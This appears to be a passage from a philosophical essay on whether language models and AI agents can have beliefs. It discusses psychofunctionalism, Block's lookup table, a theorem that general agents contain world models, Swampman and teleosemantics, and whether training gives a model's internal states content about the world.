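A behaviourist has to say that Block's machine believes whatever Aunt Bertha does. Schwitzgebel can resist this, because he holds that something with no conscious experience is at best a borderline believer. On his view, the machine falls short because it lacks experience, not because it uses a table. For robots and language models, whose consciousness he expects people to keep disputing, he proposes a substitute called "belief\*". A language model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if, among other things, it consistently says so, relies on it in answering related questions, rarely denies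 it and doesn't drop it without new evidence. Block's machine could meet these conditions for an hour, so belief\* is useful for predicting what a machine will say but not for distinguishing a lookup table from anything else that says the same.

### If belief needs the right inner workings

Psychofunctionalists agree with other functionalists that a state's causal role makes it a belief, but they leave it to scientific psychology to discover what that role is. The relevant facts are about how minds acquire, store, retrieve and change beliefs. Psychofunctionalists usually add that a belief is a stored representation. On a strict version of the view, a system whose inner workings were unlike ours would have no beliefs, even if it behaved as though it had them.

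Psychofunctionalists' strongest point is that inner workings can explain what a list of tendencies only describes. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that a street in Princeton and a nearby railway were parallel, and also that one ran north–south and the other east–west. A superficialist can say that Lewis tended to act on one of these beliefs on some occasions and on the others at other times. A psychofunctionalist can add that he may have stored the beliefs separately and retrieved them on different occasions, which would explain why he didn't notice the contradiction.

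Stored representations also have measurable effects. Someone who has learned that there are eight planets should agree with that sentence faster than with "there are fewer than 127 planets", which she probably has to work out on the spot. A superficialist may find it hard to say whether she already believed the second sentence. Superficialists also face a difficulty about causes. A glass doesn't break just because it is fragile, since something has to hit it. Similarly, a tendency to take an umbrella needs some event to set it off, and for psychofunctionalists this event is the activation of a stored representation. Schwitzgebel answers that "because" can introduce other kinds of explanation, and that we properly say a glass broke because it was fragile. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that including thoughts and feelings among the tendencies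 does not rescue his account.

Psychology has mostly studied human beings, and a theory that requires every detail of the human pattern would exclude too many other possible minds. Block imagines Martians who behave just as we do, trade with us and write for our journals. Psychologists then find that the two species process information differently, as if one had been designed to reason directly in sentences of its language and the other to translate them into logical notation first. Block insists that processing matters, but he says that calling the Martians unintelligent because of this difference would be "crude human chauvinism". His own condition rules out only certain kinds of processing, such as looking up every response in a stored list.

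A psychofunctionalist can avoid the chauvinism by describing the required workings in less detail. She could require that a system store representations, combine them in reasoning, revise them in light of evidence and use each of them for many purposes, but not that it share our reaction times or biases. Martians could meet this requirement, and perhaps computers could too, but Block's machine could not. However, she can't determine from psychology alone how detailed the description should be. The best reason for stopping at this level seems to be that everyday explanations in terms of belief rely on these workings, which brings her close to Sloman's design requirements.

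### What a capable agent must contain

The lookup table suggests that what a machine can do need not depend at all on how it is organised inside. A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) limits this independence by showing that anyone who knows how a sufficiently capable agent would choose can recover a model of the agent's environment from those choices. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous", but Richens and colleagues define it precisely as a set of estimates of how likely each action is, in each situation, to lead to each possible next situation.

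The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the probabilities never change and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions to choose from, sees the whole state, and always makes the same choice given the same goal and history. Its goals can consist of several subgoals in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and can offer alternatives. Let *n* be the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent, so *δ* measures how far it falls short. If *P* is the true probability that an action has a certain result and *P̂* is the recovered estimate, then

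|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

The estimates therefore improve as the agent becomes more successful or can pursue longer goals.

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot uses a lift whose doors open on 30% of presses, and an investigator wants to know whether the robot's choices reflect that figure. She gives it a goal it can achieve either by stepping left and then having the doors open at most *k* times in 100 presses, or by stepping right and then having them open more than *k* times. The first step has no effect on the lift and only shows which bet the robot has taken. When *k* is small, a perfect agent steps right, because the doors will probably open more than *k* times. As the investigator raises *k*, the agent switches to the left at 30, and she can divide 30 by 100 to get the probability without looking inside the robot. A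 less than perfect agent may switch a little early or late. A goal with 100 presses has 201 subgoals, so if the robot is at least 90% as successful as the best possible agent, the formula limits the error to about 0.05. Goals four times as long would roughly halve that error.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next state. To do as well as possible, such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely. If pressing the button works better than kicking the door, it presses the button, whether the chances are 30% and 20% or 90% and 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind put no limits on what the probabilities could be. They consider an environment in which every action has the same chance of success, so any choice is as good as any other, whatever that chance is.

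They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the method still worked fairly well. For the agents with the most training, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 200. These agents already had a learned model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model, but not that agents built without a model acquire one. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided *δ* is below one half, and to environments that an agent sees only in part. The second extension matters for something like the billing agent, which sees only the records and messages that reach it.

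The theorem partly supports inferring belief from capability. It shows that an agent cannot reliably reach varied, distant goals unless its choices carry accurate information about what its actions would lead to. That counts against the idea that a very capable agent might merely react to its immediate situation. But the proof uses only the agent's choices, so it applies equally to a gigantic table that lists the right action for every situation and goal. An investigator could recover a model from the table, just as a passenger can work out a train's speed from a timetable that doesn't list speeds. Richens and colleagues say their result doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else, or support deeper claims about what the agent knows.

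Beliefs can also be false, whereas the theorem recovers the true probabilities, within the margin of error, from an agent that succeeds. Richens and colleagues describe a variant for agents that may be mistaken. If an agent does nearly as well as possible, judged by its own model, an investigator can recover that model from the same bets, even if it is wrong about the world. This is much closer to finding out what an agent believes, but it assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, which the sceptic about the lookup table doubts. To settle that doubt, an investigator would have to look inside the agent, change the part that seems to represent the lift, and see whether all the choices that depend on the lift change with it.

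## Why some philosophers require a history

Suppose the investigator looks inside the robot, finds a part that seems to represent the lift, and confirms that every choice involving the lift depends on it. Philosophers who accept the historical condition would say she has found something that works like a belief, but she can't tell whether it is one until she knows how it got there. A belief has to be about something in particular and capable of being wrong, and they argue that a system's present state and abilities are not enough for either.

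### Swampman

Donald Davidson illustrated the condition in 1987 with a story. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson held that Swampman cannot recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and that he has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds he makes.

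The point about the friends is easy to accept, since "recognise", like "remember", plainly depends on the past. The claim that Swampman has no thoughts at all is much stronger. In a passage quoted in *Why ‘Swampman’ would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson*, Davidson supports it by saying that physically similar people can differ in what they think, just as they can differ in whether they are grandfathers or sunburned. A burn from a lamp might be impossible for a doctor to distinguish from sunburn, but it would not be sunburn, because the sun didn't cause it. Davidson held that a thought about something also requires the right kind of cause.

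Three years later, in an essay on the Turing test, he applied this idea to computers. A computer that gives sensible answers may only be arranging words correctly. To find out whether it means anything by them, an interpreter has to see what in their shared surroundings causes its answers, and a typed conversation doesn't show this. Davidson's objection differs from Block's, which was that the test ignores what goes on inside the machine. On Davidson's view, words have meaning only for something with a history of dealing with objects and with other speakers, so without such a history the billing agent's note about exchange rates would mean nothing, even if it was useful.

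Some biologists doubt that Swampman is possible, because large molecules such as haemoglobin need a long series of reactions in the right order and don't form when amino acids are thrown together. This objection matters less for machines, since an accident could in principle produce the same list of weights as training.

A more serious difficulty is that Davidson's conclusion fits badly with the rest of his philosophy. He held that we can work out what a speaker means by matching the sentences she accepts to the circumstances that prompt them, on the assumption that most of her beliefs are true. An interpreter using this method would understand Swampman, because Swampman says what Davidson would say in the same circumstances. *Why ‘Swampman’ would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* reports a criticism by Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig, who point out that Davidson would have to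 add a requirement about the past and that his account of interpretation provides no basis for it. Anyone persuaded by the Swampman example therefore needs a separate argument that thought requires a history. Teleosemantics offers one that starts from the fact that thoughts can be mistaken.

### How a past makes error possible

A frog will snap at almost anything small and dark that moves past it. In a pond, this is usually a fly. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, discusses a frog that swallows a lead pellet someone has tossed to it. We naturally say that the frog has made a mistake, and that a signal from its eye meant there was a fly when there wasn't one.

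It is hard to say why a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Pellets set off the frog's signal just as flies do. If the signal means whatever sets it off, then it means "fly or pellet", or perhaps "small dark moving thing", and it was correct. We could explain away any error this way, by widening the signal's meaning to include whatever caused it. Counting how often each cause occurs doesn't help, because a laboratory frog might see nothing but pellets all its life. Listing what the frog would do in other situations doesn't help either, since it would snap at pellets in many of those too.

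We need a standard for what the signal is supposed to correspond to, even when it doesn't. People set such standards for the things they make. A doorbell is supposed to ring when someone presses the button, so a ring caused by a short circuit is misleading. Nobody designed the frog, so the standard for its signal has to come from somewhere else.

According to teleosemantics, the standard comes from the frog's ancestry. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping explains why we have hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops is failing to do what it is supposed to do. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* says that most teleosemantic theories define a trait's function as the effect that explains why natural selection recently favoured traits of that type.

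This signal helped the frog's ancestors eat because flies usually set it off. Frogs have the signal today because it helped their ancestors catch flies, not pellets. It is therefore supposed to occur when there is a fly, and it is false when a pellet sets it off. The frog's mistakes don't change what happened to its ancestors, so this standard stays the same however often the frog fails to meet it. A frog formed by chance would snap at the same things, but its signal couldn't be false, because without ancestors it would have no such standard.

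Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, reduces the argument about Swampman to two premises: a state has content only if it can be correct or incorrect by some standard, and no such standard applies to something without a past. So Swampman's states have no content.

Ancestry may still leave it partly open what the frog's signal represents. The flies that fed ancestral frogs were also small, dark and moving. If the signal's function was to detect small dark moving things, it was accurate about the pellet, and the mistake occurred later in the frog's brain. Dennett thinks it helps to ask what a mechanism is for. Many animals, for example, have nerve cells that respond to patterns with left–right symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that these cells serve roughly to detect that something is looking at you, because almost nothing in nature shows this symmetry except another animal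 facing you. But where the evidence supports two accounts of a function equally well, Dennett holds that there is no further fact about which is right.

Fred Dretske looked for a more definite answer in learning. In *Machines and the Mental* (1985), he argued that a computer manipulates symbols but has no access to what they stand for. The symbols mean something to the people who use the computer, but that meaning doesn't affect what the computer does. *Explaining Behavior* (1988) describes how learning could let meaning affect behavior. Suppose a young bird eats a striped caterpillar and gets sick. A state of its brain already indicates when such a caterpillar is in front of it. After a few more bad meals, that state makes the bird turn away, and the state has gained this control over the bird's movements *because* of what it indicates. The state now has the function of indicating such caterpillars,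 so if a harmless lookalike triggers it, the bird has made a mistake.

Dretske accepted that this rules out innate beliefs. He told Dennett in a letter that we could in principle create a machine that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it from the start. Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske would need a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be wrong. Dennett added that if learning can give a state a function during one animal's life, natural selection should be able to do so over the life of a species. This seems right, since both processes keep a mechanism because of what it has done.

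Ruth Millikan requires both an evolutionary history and a personal one. She wrote in 1984 that an exact double of you, formed by a cosmic accident, would have no beliefs, hopes or fears, because its evolutionary history would be wrong. On her view, your thoughts are about particular things because you have dealt with those things, or with people who have, and evolution determines how those dealings fix what your thoughts are about.

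### A theory of belief or a rule about a word?

The philosophers Sloman charges with "linguistic imperialism" say they are offering a theory of what beliefs are. His charge would be fair if they were simply deciding who may use the word "belief". Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, so a liquid with a different composition would not be water even if it looked and tasted the same. Ryder's *Teleosemantics and Swampman* attributes to David Papineau the reply that teleosemantics is the same kind of theory. If so, the intuition that Swampman has beliefs deserves no more weight than the intuition that the other liquid is water. Millikan's *On Knowing the Meaning; With a Coda on Swampman* (2010) similarly argues that we can't discover the meanings of basic empirical terms by reflection alone, because speakers don't pass on a shared set of criteria for applying them.

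The comparison with water shows that a theory can overrule an intuition, but it doesn't favour a historical theory. Whether something is water depends on its present composition, so water that formed by chance yesterday is still water. Historical theorists need belief to be more like a biological species. Biologists generally classify animals by descent, so an animal exactly like a dog but with no dogs among its ancestors would not be a dog.

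Dretske gave an example closer to belief, in which a whirlwind assembles an exact copy of his Toyota, including the fuel gauge. The needle falls as the tank empties, but nothing has given the gauge the function of showing how much fuel is left, so Dretske expected us to agree that it doesn't represent the fuel level. But a driver who found the car could use the gauge straight away, and some people will think that is enough for it to represent the fuel level.

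In *On Swampkinds* (1996), Millikan tries to show that more than the use of a word is at stake. She begins with a dispute, reported by William James, about whether some campers had "gone around" a squirrel that always kept to the far side of a tree. They had been to the north, east, south and west of it, but never behind it. Usually someone who does one of these things does the other, and when someone does only one, we can choose whether to call it "going around". Similarly, a man who thinks about his wife usually has an evolved brain, has dealt with her before, has a brain wired in a certain way, and tends to respond to her and not to other people. Swampman has only some of these features, so perhaps we can also choose whether to say that he thinks about her.

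Millikan answers that the sciences depend on what she calls real kinds, groups whose members resemble one another for a good reason. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs inherit their organs from common ancestors and selection removes most harmful variations. Human beings form a real kind in the same way. Davidson and Swampman belong to another because they have the same inner constitution, but they are probably its only members. The smallest real kind that includes both you and Swampman is physical objects. We can infer that Swampman salivates, but only because he duplicates Davidson, who does. Facts about humans in general don't make it likely that something formed by accident in a swamp would salivate.

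She concludes that human psychology doesn't apply to Swampman and that none of his organs can work well or badly. If his brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking.

The argument about kinds may show that Swampman is not human, but belief could belong to a more general science. Millikan anticipates this objection and replies that defining something by its functional organisation has logical and mathematical consequences, but no empirical ones unless we also specify the kind of hardware. But the theorem about world models is a mathematical consequence of this kind, and it is informative about agents of any ancestry. A general theory of belief might consist largely of such results, so Millikan's reply is less damaging than it first appears.

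Her other argument is a greater threat to the capability view. Suppose someone claims that Swampman can think about Davidson's wife because he would respond to her and to hardly anyone else. They must then say in which situations he would do this. They can't consider only his actual encounters, because he may mistake her sister for her, and he may never come across some of the things he seems to think about, such as molybdenum. But possible encounters include ones where he fails to recognise her in disguise or meets a perfect lookalike from Australia. They must also decide whether he may wear glasses or use a telescope, and whether to count what he would do at a testing ground for mechanical rabbits.

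Millikan argues that counting only normal conditions still requires a history, because what is normal for someone's perception depends on how she came to have it. Millikan herself can tell beeches from elms at some distance in reasonable light because her perceptual systems have been trained to do so. Swampman has had no training and has never been in any conditions, so none are normal for him. Millikan admits that she is partly shifting the burden of proof, but it is fair to ask which conditions count, because the "open range of situations" that defines a capability includes some in which the system would be deceived.

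### A duplicate that behaves just the same

Anyone who can predict what Davidson will do by considering what he believes and wants can predict Swampman in the same way. History also seems to make no difference to what causes Swampman's movements. Davidson argued that when someone acts for a reason, a belief and a desire cause the action (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Donald Davidson*). If Davidson flips a switch because he wants light and believes the switch will provide it, a brain event of exactly the same kind makes Swampman flip the switch. According to *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023), one standard complaint against historical theories is that they leave content unable to cause or explain anything.

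Historical theorists can reply that a mechanism's past explains why it exists and why it is connected as it is, without having to act again each time the mechanism operates. They can also accept that someone who only wants to predict Swampman's behavior may ignore his history, just as someone treating a burn may not care whether the sun caused it. But that concession makes it less clear why the rest of us should care about his history.

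Ryder and Lalor have each tried to make the result easier to accept. Ryder compares the brain to a machine that makes a mould of an object and uses it to produce a scale model. A model hat represents the particular hat that served as its template. If the machine malfunctions and produces a blob that looks like Elvis, the blob doesn't represent Elvis. On this view, Swampman's brain contains a structure that matches Davidson's house but doesn't represent it, because the house was never its template.

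The match between Swampman's internal states and the world is still useful. A hiker could find her way around Davidson's house with a rock that happened to have the same layout, and Swampman can find his way around it because his internal states happen to match it too. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* therefore gives these states a "pragmatic" content, based on what they fit and what he would apply them to. We can say that he opened the door because he wanted to see his mother and expected to find her inside, even though, strictly speaking, his expectation is neither true nor false.

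On Ryder's view, Swampman also has genuine beliefs and desires, because a state can be a belief without having any content that could be true or false. Someone with a model of a kitchen sink could enter the positions of the taps and read off how hot the water will be, or enter the temperature she wants and read off where to turn the taps. A model in the brain works like a belief when used in the first way and like a desire when used in the second. Swampman's brain can use its models in both ways. Ryder therefore requires a past only for a state to be about something, not for it to be a belief or desire.

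The difference between pragmatic and ordinary content appears mainly when someone makes a mistake. If Davidson confuses beeches with elms, the trees that shaped the relevant part of his brain determine which kind he has false beliefs about. If one of Swampman's brain structures fits beeches and elms equally well, nothing determines which kind he is wrong about.

Lalor thinks Swampman acquires ordinary content almost at once. He imagines that he is about to wave away a fly when his own duplicate appears and starts moving its hand in the same way. If there is a fly near the duplicate too, its eyes will follow the fly and its hand will adjust. This feedback reinforces the brain structures guiding the hand, which explains why they persist. Evolution provides such an explanation over generations and learning provides one within a lifetime, and Lalor sees no reason why a single action couldn't.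 We accept that someone is riding a bicycle even if she managed it at the first attempt.

Lalor's duplicate doesn't get all its content at once. It can't think about the politician Pat Buchanan until it has had some contact with him, perhaps just by hearing his name. If something moved it from planet to planet every instant, and each planet had a different species that looked like a fly, it would have no thoughts about any of those species.

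If this is right, a newly made machine could satisfy the historical condition within seconds of being switched on. But such a brief history probably cannot do what historical theorists need it to do. Suppose a frog forms by chance and the first thing it sees is a pellet. It follows the pellet with its eyes and catches it, and the feedback reinforces its signal. The signal would then seem to mean "pellet", but we wanted to count the frog's signalling at a pellet as a mistake.

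### The coin tester in Panama

Dennett criticises a different claim, that people's thoughts have a definite meaning of their own, whereas machines' states get their meaning only from us. His main example is a device in an American drinks machine that goes into a state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. A metal slug sometimes puts it into Q too, and this counts as a mistake only because people built and use the device to accept quarters.

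Now suppose someone moves the device to Panama. Standard vending machines can't distinguish the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from American quarters, because US mints struck both from the same stock. The device still accepts exactly the same pieces of metal. But if the owner of the local drinks franchise has chosen it to accept quarter-balboas, an American quarter now counts as a slug.

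This example shows that two devices can respond in exactly the same way and yet differ in what counts as a mistake, which supports the historical theorists. Dennett agrees with Millikan that whether the first quarter-balboa counts as a correct acceptance depends on whether someone selected the device for that job. If it had arrived in Panama by accident, its first acceptance would have meant nothing. The example can look like an objection to historical theories because the meaning of Q changes while the device and its ten years of service in America remain the same, but the selection in Panama is also part of the device's history.

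Dennett thinks that human thoughts are no different in principle. To show this, he asks you to imagine that you want to see the twenty-fifth century and plan to sleep in a capsule until 2401. You can't rely on your descendants to look after the capsule, so you build a robot to carry it. The robot has to find energy, anticipate danger and decide whether to cooperate with rival robots on similar missions. You can't foresee all of this, so you design the robot to make its own plans. Some of these plans may take a century, and another robot may even persuade yours to abandon you.

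Someone who thinks that no artefact has original intentionality must say that a robot only seems to plan, because its purposes derive from its maker's. Dennett replies that if the robot's origins make its intentionality merely derived, then ours is derived too. He borrows Richard Dawkins's picture of living things as survival machines, which natural selection built for the benefit of their genes.

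The two cases differ in that you built the robot for a purpose, whereas natural selection involves no intentions. Dretske could use this difference to argue that functions produced by selection or learning don't depend on anyone's intentions. But it is hard to see why a purpose nobody intended would be better at making a thought genuine. The robot example is a strong reply to anyone who would disqualify a machine simply because someone designed it. It doesn't refute the requirement of a history, because the robot has one too, and an accidental copy of the robot would raise the Swampman problem again.

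### Functions without a past

The owner in Panama chose the coin tester for what it would do there, and some philosophers think that functions in general depend on what a thing would do. On Bigelow and Pargetter's propensity theory (*Functions*, 1987), a trait has a function if it gives a creature a standing tendency that improves its chances of survival in its natural habitat. A bee's sting has a function even though most bees never sting anything.

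Some critics of historical theories imagine a world exactly like ours that came into existence by chance five minutes ago. On a historical theory, no heart in that world has the function of pumping blood, and the critics find this hard to accept. They also argue that historical theories rule out a useful explanation, that a new trait survived because of its function. If having a function just means having helped earlier creatures to survive, then a new trait doesn't have one yet, and an old trait's function can't explain why it survived. A historical theorist can answer that the trait survived because of its useful effects, which we can later call its function.

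The sound of a heartbeat is a problem for the propensity theory. The sound now helps people survive because doctors listen to it, but alerting doctors doesn't seem to be its function. Bigelow and Pargetter reply that the sound is an unavoidable by-product of pumping and would occur whether or not it helped anyone. They suggest that a careful version of the theory might exclude such cases.

Suppose a frog forms by chance beside a pond this morning. Snapping at its signal will feed it if a fly set off the signal, but not if a pellet did. On this theory, the signal's function is therefore to pick out flies, and the frog makes a mistake when it swallows a pellet. Because this explanation of error doesn't depend on any earlier frogs, it is the best reason to doubt that error always requires a past.

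However, it depends on the frog being beside a pond. Suppose the frog forms in a laboratory instead, where a technician feeds it whenever it swallows a pellet. Its signal would then seem to have the function of picking out pellets. We could say that an ordinary frog's natural habitat is still the pond, even in the laboratory. Bigelow and Pargetter allow that after a sudden change, "natural habitat" refers at first to the old surroundings and only later to the new ones, but a frog that has just formed has no old surroundings for the term to refer to.

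Malformed organs are another problem for the propensity theory. A heart too malformed to pump does nothing for its owner's survival, so on this theory it doesn't seem to have a function that it fails to perform. We could say that it fails to do what other hearts do, but then we need to know what makes it a heart. Nanay (2010), in *A Modal Theory of Function*, argues that this question is a problem for historical theories too. They explain your heart's function by what earlier hearts did, but an organ seems to count as a heart because of its function, so the explanation is circular. Shape can't settle which organs are hearts, since malformed hearts are still hearts. Common descent would group too many organs together, since an eagle's wings and an ancient amphibian's forelegs share an ancestry.

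Nanay solves this by considering only the individual organ and asking what would help its owner. He compares possible worlds, or ways things could have been, some of which are closer to the actual world than others. Pumping is a function of your heart if some fairly close worlds in which it pumps and thereby improves your fitness are closer than any in which it pumps without improving your fitness. A heart that has stopped can meet this condition, so it still has the function of pumping and counts as failing to perform it. Swampman's heart meets the condition too. Nanay's left foot could serve as a paddle, but paddling is not one of its functions, because in the closest worlds where he uses it to swim fast, doing so does not improve his fitness.

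In *The Modal Theory of Function Is Not about Functions*, Artiga (2014) objects that this definition counts some effects as functions when they aren't, and excludes some that are. By this definition, if people feed a nightingale because they like its song, pleasing people is a function of the song. If your retina and optic nerve are both damaged, your retina has no function, because in the closest worlds where it responds to light, the nerve is still damaged and the response doesn't help you. Nanay says that which worlds count depends on what we are trying to explain. Artiga replies that a theory that relies on people's purposes can't explain how anything comes to have a purpose.

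Even if the theory works for hearts, it may not work for beliefs. In *Teleosemantics without Etiology* (2014), Nanay proposes that a mental state represents something if carrying information about it would contribute to the organism's fitness. He limits this to states that directly guide actions such as picking up a cup. He excludes beliefs and desires because he isn't sure what functions beliefs have, or whether carrying information is one of them. The billing agent also has no offspring, so it doesn't have fitness in the biological sense. For artefacts, Bigelow and Pargetter suggest considering what people would select them for, which again makes the standard depend on the users' purposes.

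Timothy Schroeder's theory, which Hundertmark also examines, is easier to apply to a machine. On this theory, functions come from regulation, and a state represents something if the system would change the state whenever the two failed to match. The billing agent seems disposed to correct its errors in this way. If it found that the exchange rates it had called out of date were current, it would correct its notes.

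Hundertmark presents a dilemma for all such theories. A person who thinks she sees a cup may be unable to correct herself because the lights have gone out. If her actual surroundings determine what she is disposed to do, her experience loses its content in the dark, which is absurd. The alternative is to ask what she would do under standard conditions, just as a sugar cube wrapped in cling film is soluble because it would dissolve in water under standard conditions, without the film. But then something has to determine which conditions are standard, and Hundertmark argues that the most plausible candidates are design and selection, both of which are part of a thing's history.

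A system's present structure can reveal more about its standard conditions than this allows. An engineer who examined an eye without knowing where it came from could work out that it needs light, and she could see that the billing agent needs access to the records it checks. But she couldn't work out whether the frog's signal is for flies or for pellets, since the frog's eye works equally well with both. A past seems most useful when the system itself can't tell the candidates apart, because it can help settle what a state is about. The billing agent's mistake about the table is different, because the agent could discover it by checking the records and would then change its notes. Davidson would still ask what makes those notes be about exchange rates.

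## Whether design or training can supply the missing history

If the historical theorists are right, nothing can be about exchange rates, or be wrong about them, without a suitable past. This would exclude a machine that formed by chance. The billing agent does have a past, since engineers designed it and training set its weights. Whether that past is suitable depends on where functions come from.

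A thing can acquire a function in at least three ways. Someone may intend it to do a job, as the maker of a doorbell does. Some process may favour it over alternatives because of what it does, as natural selection favoured hearts that pump. Or feedback may reshape it during its lifetime, as a few bad meals reshaped the brain of Dretske's bird. AI companies can use all three. Their engineers decide what a model is for, they may train several versions and release the one that works best, and they adjust each version's weights in response to its errors.

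A designer's intention explains most when people write a program line by line. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) give a short program that tests whether a number is prime by trying to divide it by smaller numbers. When it prints that 5009 is prime, we can point to the lines that make this a report about primeness. They contrast it with SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that a bank uses to assess mortgage applicants. SmartCredit has ten layers of 128 units, and the bank can't say what a number in the middle of it means. The bank intends the final score to measure credit risk, but it has no intentions for the units inside. So a designer's purpose may settle what the output is for without giving the internal states any function, and a theory of belief usually needs to explain those states.

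Cappelen and Dever look for the answer in the network's history and surroundings, especially its training. They compare searching for it in the network's calculations to examining the atoms of a krone coin to find out why it has value.

### How training changes a network

In pretraining, a number called the loss measures how badly the network predicted the next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

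loss = −ln *p*.

If the text is "The capital of Poland is" and the next word is "Warsaw", a network that gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.2 has a loss of about 1.61, and one that gives it 0.25 has a loss of about 1.39. A probability of 1 would bring the loss to zero.

An algorithm called gradient descent then works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger. It moves every weight a small step in whichever direction lowers the loss:

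new weight = old weight − *η* × slope,

where the slope is the change in loss per unit change in the weight, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. If raising a weight by 0.001 would lower the loss by 0.0002, the slope is −0.2, and with *η* at 0.01 the weight goes up by 0.002. The weights can change even when the network's best guess was right, since it was probably less than certain.

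Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe training as a form of artificial selection, in which arrangements of weights that reduce the loss tend to stay. Unlike natural selection, it involves no population of rival networks and no deaths. The crucial difference, they think, is that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes weights in the direction of lower loss. But they don't think this matters to teleosemantics, because both processes create a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. That seems right, particularly if learning can give states functions as well as evolution can, since a bird can learn to avoid caterpillars without random changes to its brain.

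A weight doesn't gain a function just by surviving training, though. It may stay the same because it has no effect on the loss, or because any small change in either direction would make the loss worse. The weight's effect explains its survival only in the second case.

There is also a gap between what training changes and what might represent something. Training changes a network's weights, while Goldstein and Levinstein think the representations are activations, the temporary patterns of activity that the weights produce as the network processes a particular text. But frogs have the same gap, since natural selection acted only on the inherited structure that produces signals in a frog's eye, not on the signal present at a given moment.

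Historical theorists still need to say which outcomes of all this count as successes. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses an answer from the philosopher Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). Shea lists three processes that can stabilise a way of behaving, or make it likely to persist: natural selection, contribution to the individual's survival, and learning from feedback. An outcome is a success if past outcomes of the same kind helped create or strengthen the disposition that produced it. Training a language model involves feedback. Survival may also play a part, since a company keeps running a model that customers pay for, but this preserves the whole model and doesn't select any particular state inside it.

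### Predicting text or tracking the world

Even if training can supply functions, they might all be functions of predicting words. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, hold that a state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing, as smoke does about fire, and selection or learning favoured it because it carried that information. They argue that a model can get the information indirectly, through what people have written. That history of selection or learning is harder to supply, because the pretraining loss depends only on whether the network predicted the text.

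Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model that completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" is then wrong about Poland, but it has predicted the text correctly. Williams thinks that if the model has only had pretraining, its task is to predict text, so it has succeeded. Such training would never have discouraged a falsehood that most writers repeat.

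Tracking the world could still be a good way to predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some understanding of physics would help a network to predict the next word of a physics textbook. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a network needs far less storage to represent a situation than to memorise the vast number of ways people can describe it. Training should therefore favour states that track situations. Those states can be about situations even though the loss measures only text. Similarly, evolution favours only what helps creatures to leave descendants, but the frog's signal is about flies rather than descendants because it helped frogs by detecting flies.

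Whether training produces such states is an empirical question. Coelho Mollo and Millière's strongest example is a network that was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and came to track the positions of the pieces. They accept that a game is an unusually favourable case because it has fixed rules and a small set of pieces, and they claim only that pretraining can produce such states in limited domains.

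Williams examines a rival explanation using a different theory of representation, on which a state represents something partly by sharing its structure, as a map does. If the relations among a network's states for countries and capitals mirror the relations among the actual places, the states might represent those places. But such a match can be a coincidence, as it would be if distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain matched distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore requires the system to use the correspondence. Its processing must be sensitive to the relations among its states, and its success must depend on how closely those relations match the structure of the thing represented.

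A language model's states might match geography only because they match the statistics of words, which reflect geography. Williams proposes testing this with cases where the two differ. For example, writers may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, the capital, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. A researcher could adjust a model's states to better fit the real capitals, then adjust them to better fit the word statistics, and compare the effects on performance. What counts as better performance depends on the model's history. A model that has had only pretraining performs better when it gives higher probabilities to the words people actually write, even when those words are false. Williams notes that an existing experiment on city locations instead scored such models against the true answers, and didn't test whether word statistics explained the match.

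Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can create a new function. If someone gives a model several colour words paired with numerical coordinates, the model may begin to pursue the task of getting colours right, though its weights stay the same. This stretches the idea of selection a long way. The billing agent's notes look like a better example of selection, since the claim about the exchange rates remains in them only because two rival explanations failed their tests. But the agent could test the claim only if it was already about something, so the tests can't have given the claim its content.

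### Training on labels, preferences and results

Later stages of training add other standards of success. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's simplest example, judges rank pairs of answers solely by truthfulness. Training on these rankings strengthens internal states that carry information about the world, because that information helps make answers true. Those states then have the function of carrying it, even if the model still makes many mistakes. Williams reaches a similar conclusion, since an answer's falsehood now helps cause the change that makes such answers less likely. After this training, predicting text serves to get facts right, whereas in pretraining tracking the world is at best a means of predicting text.

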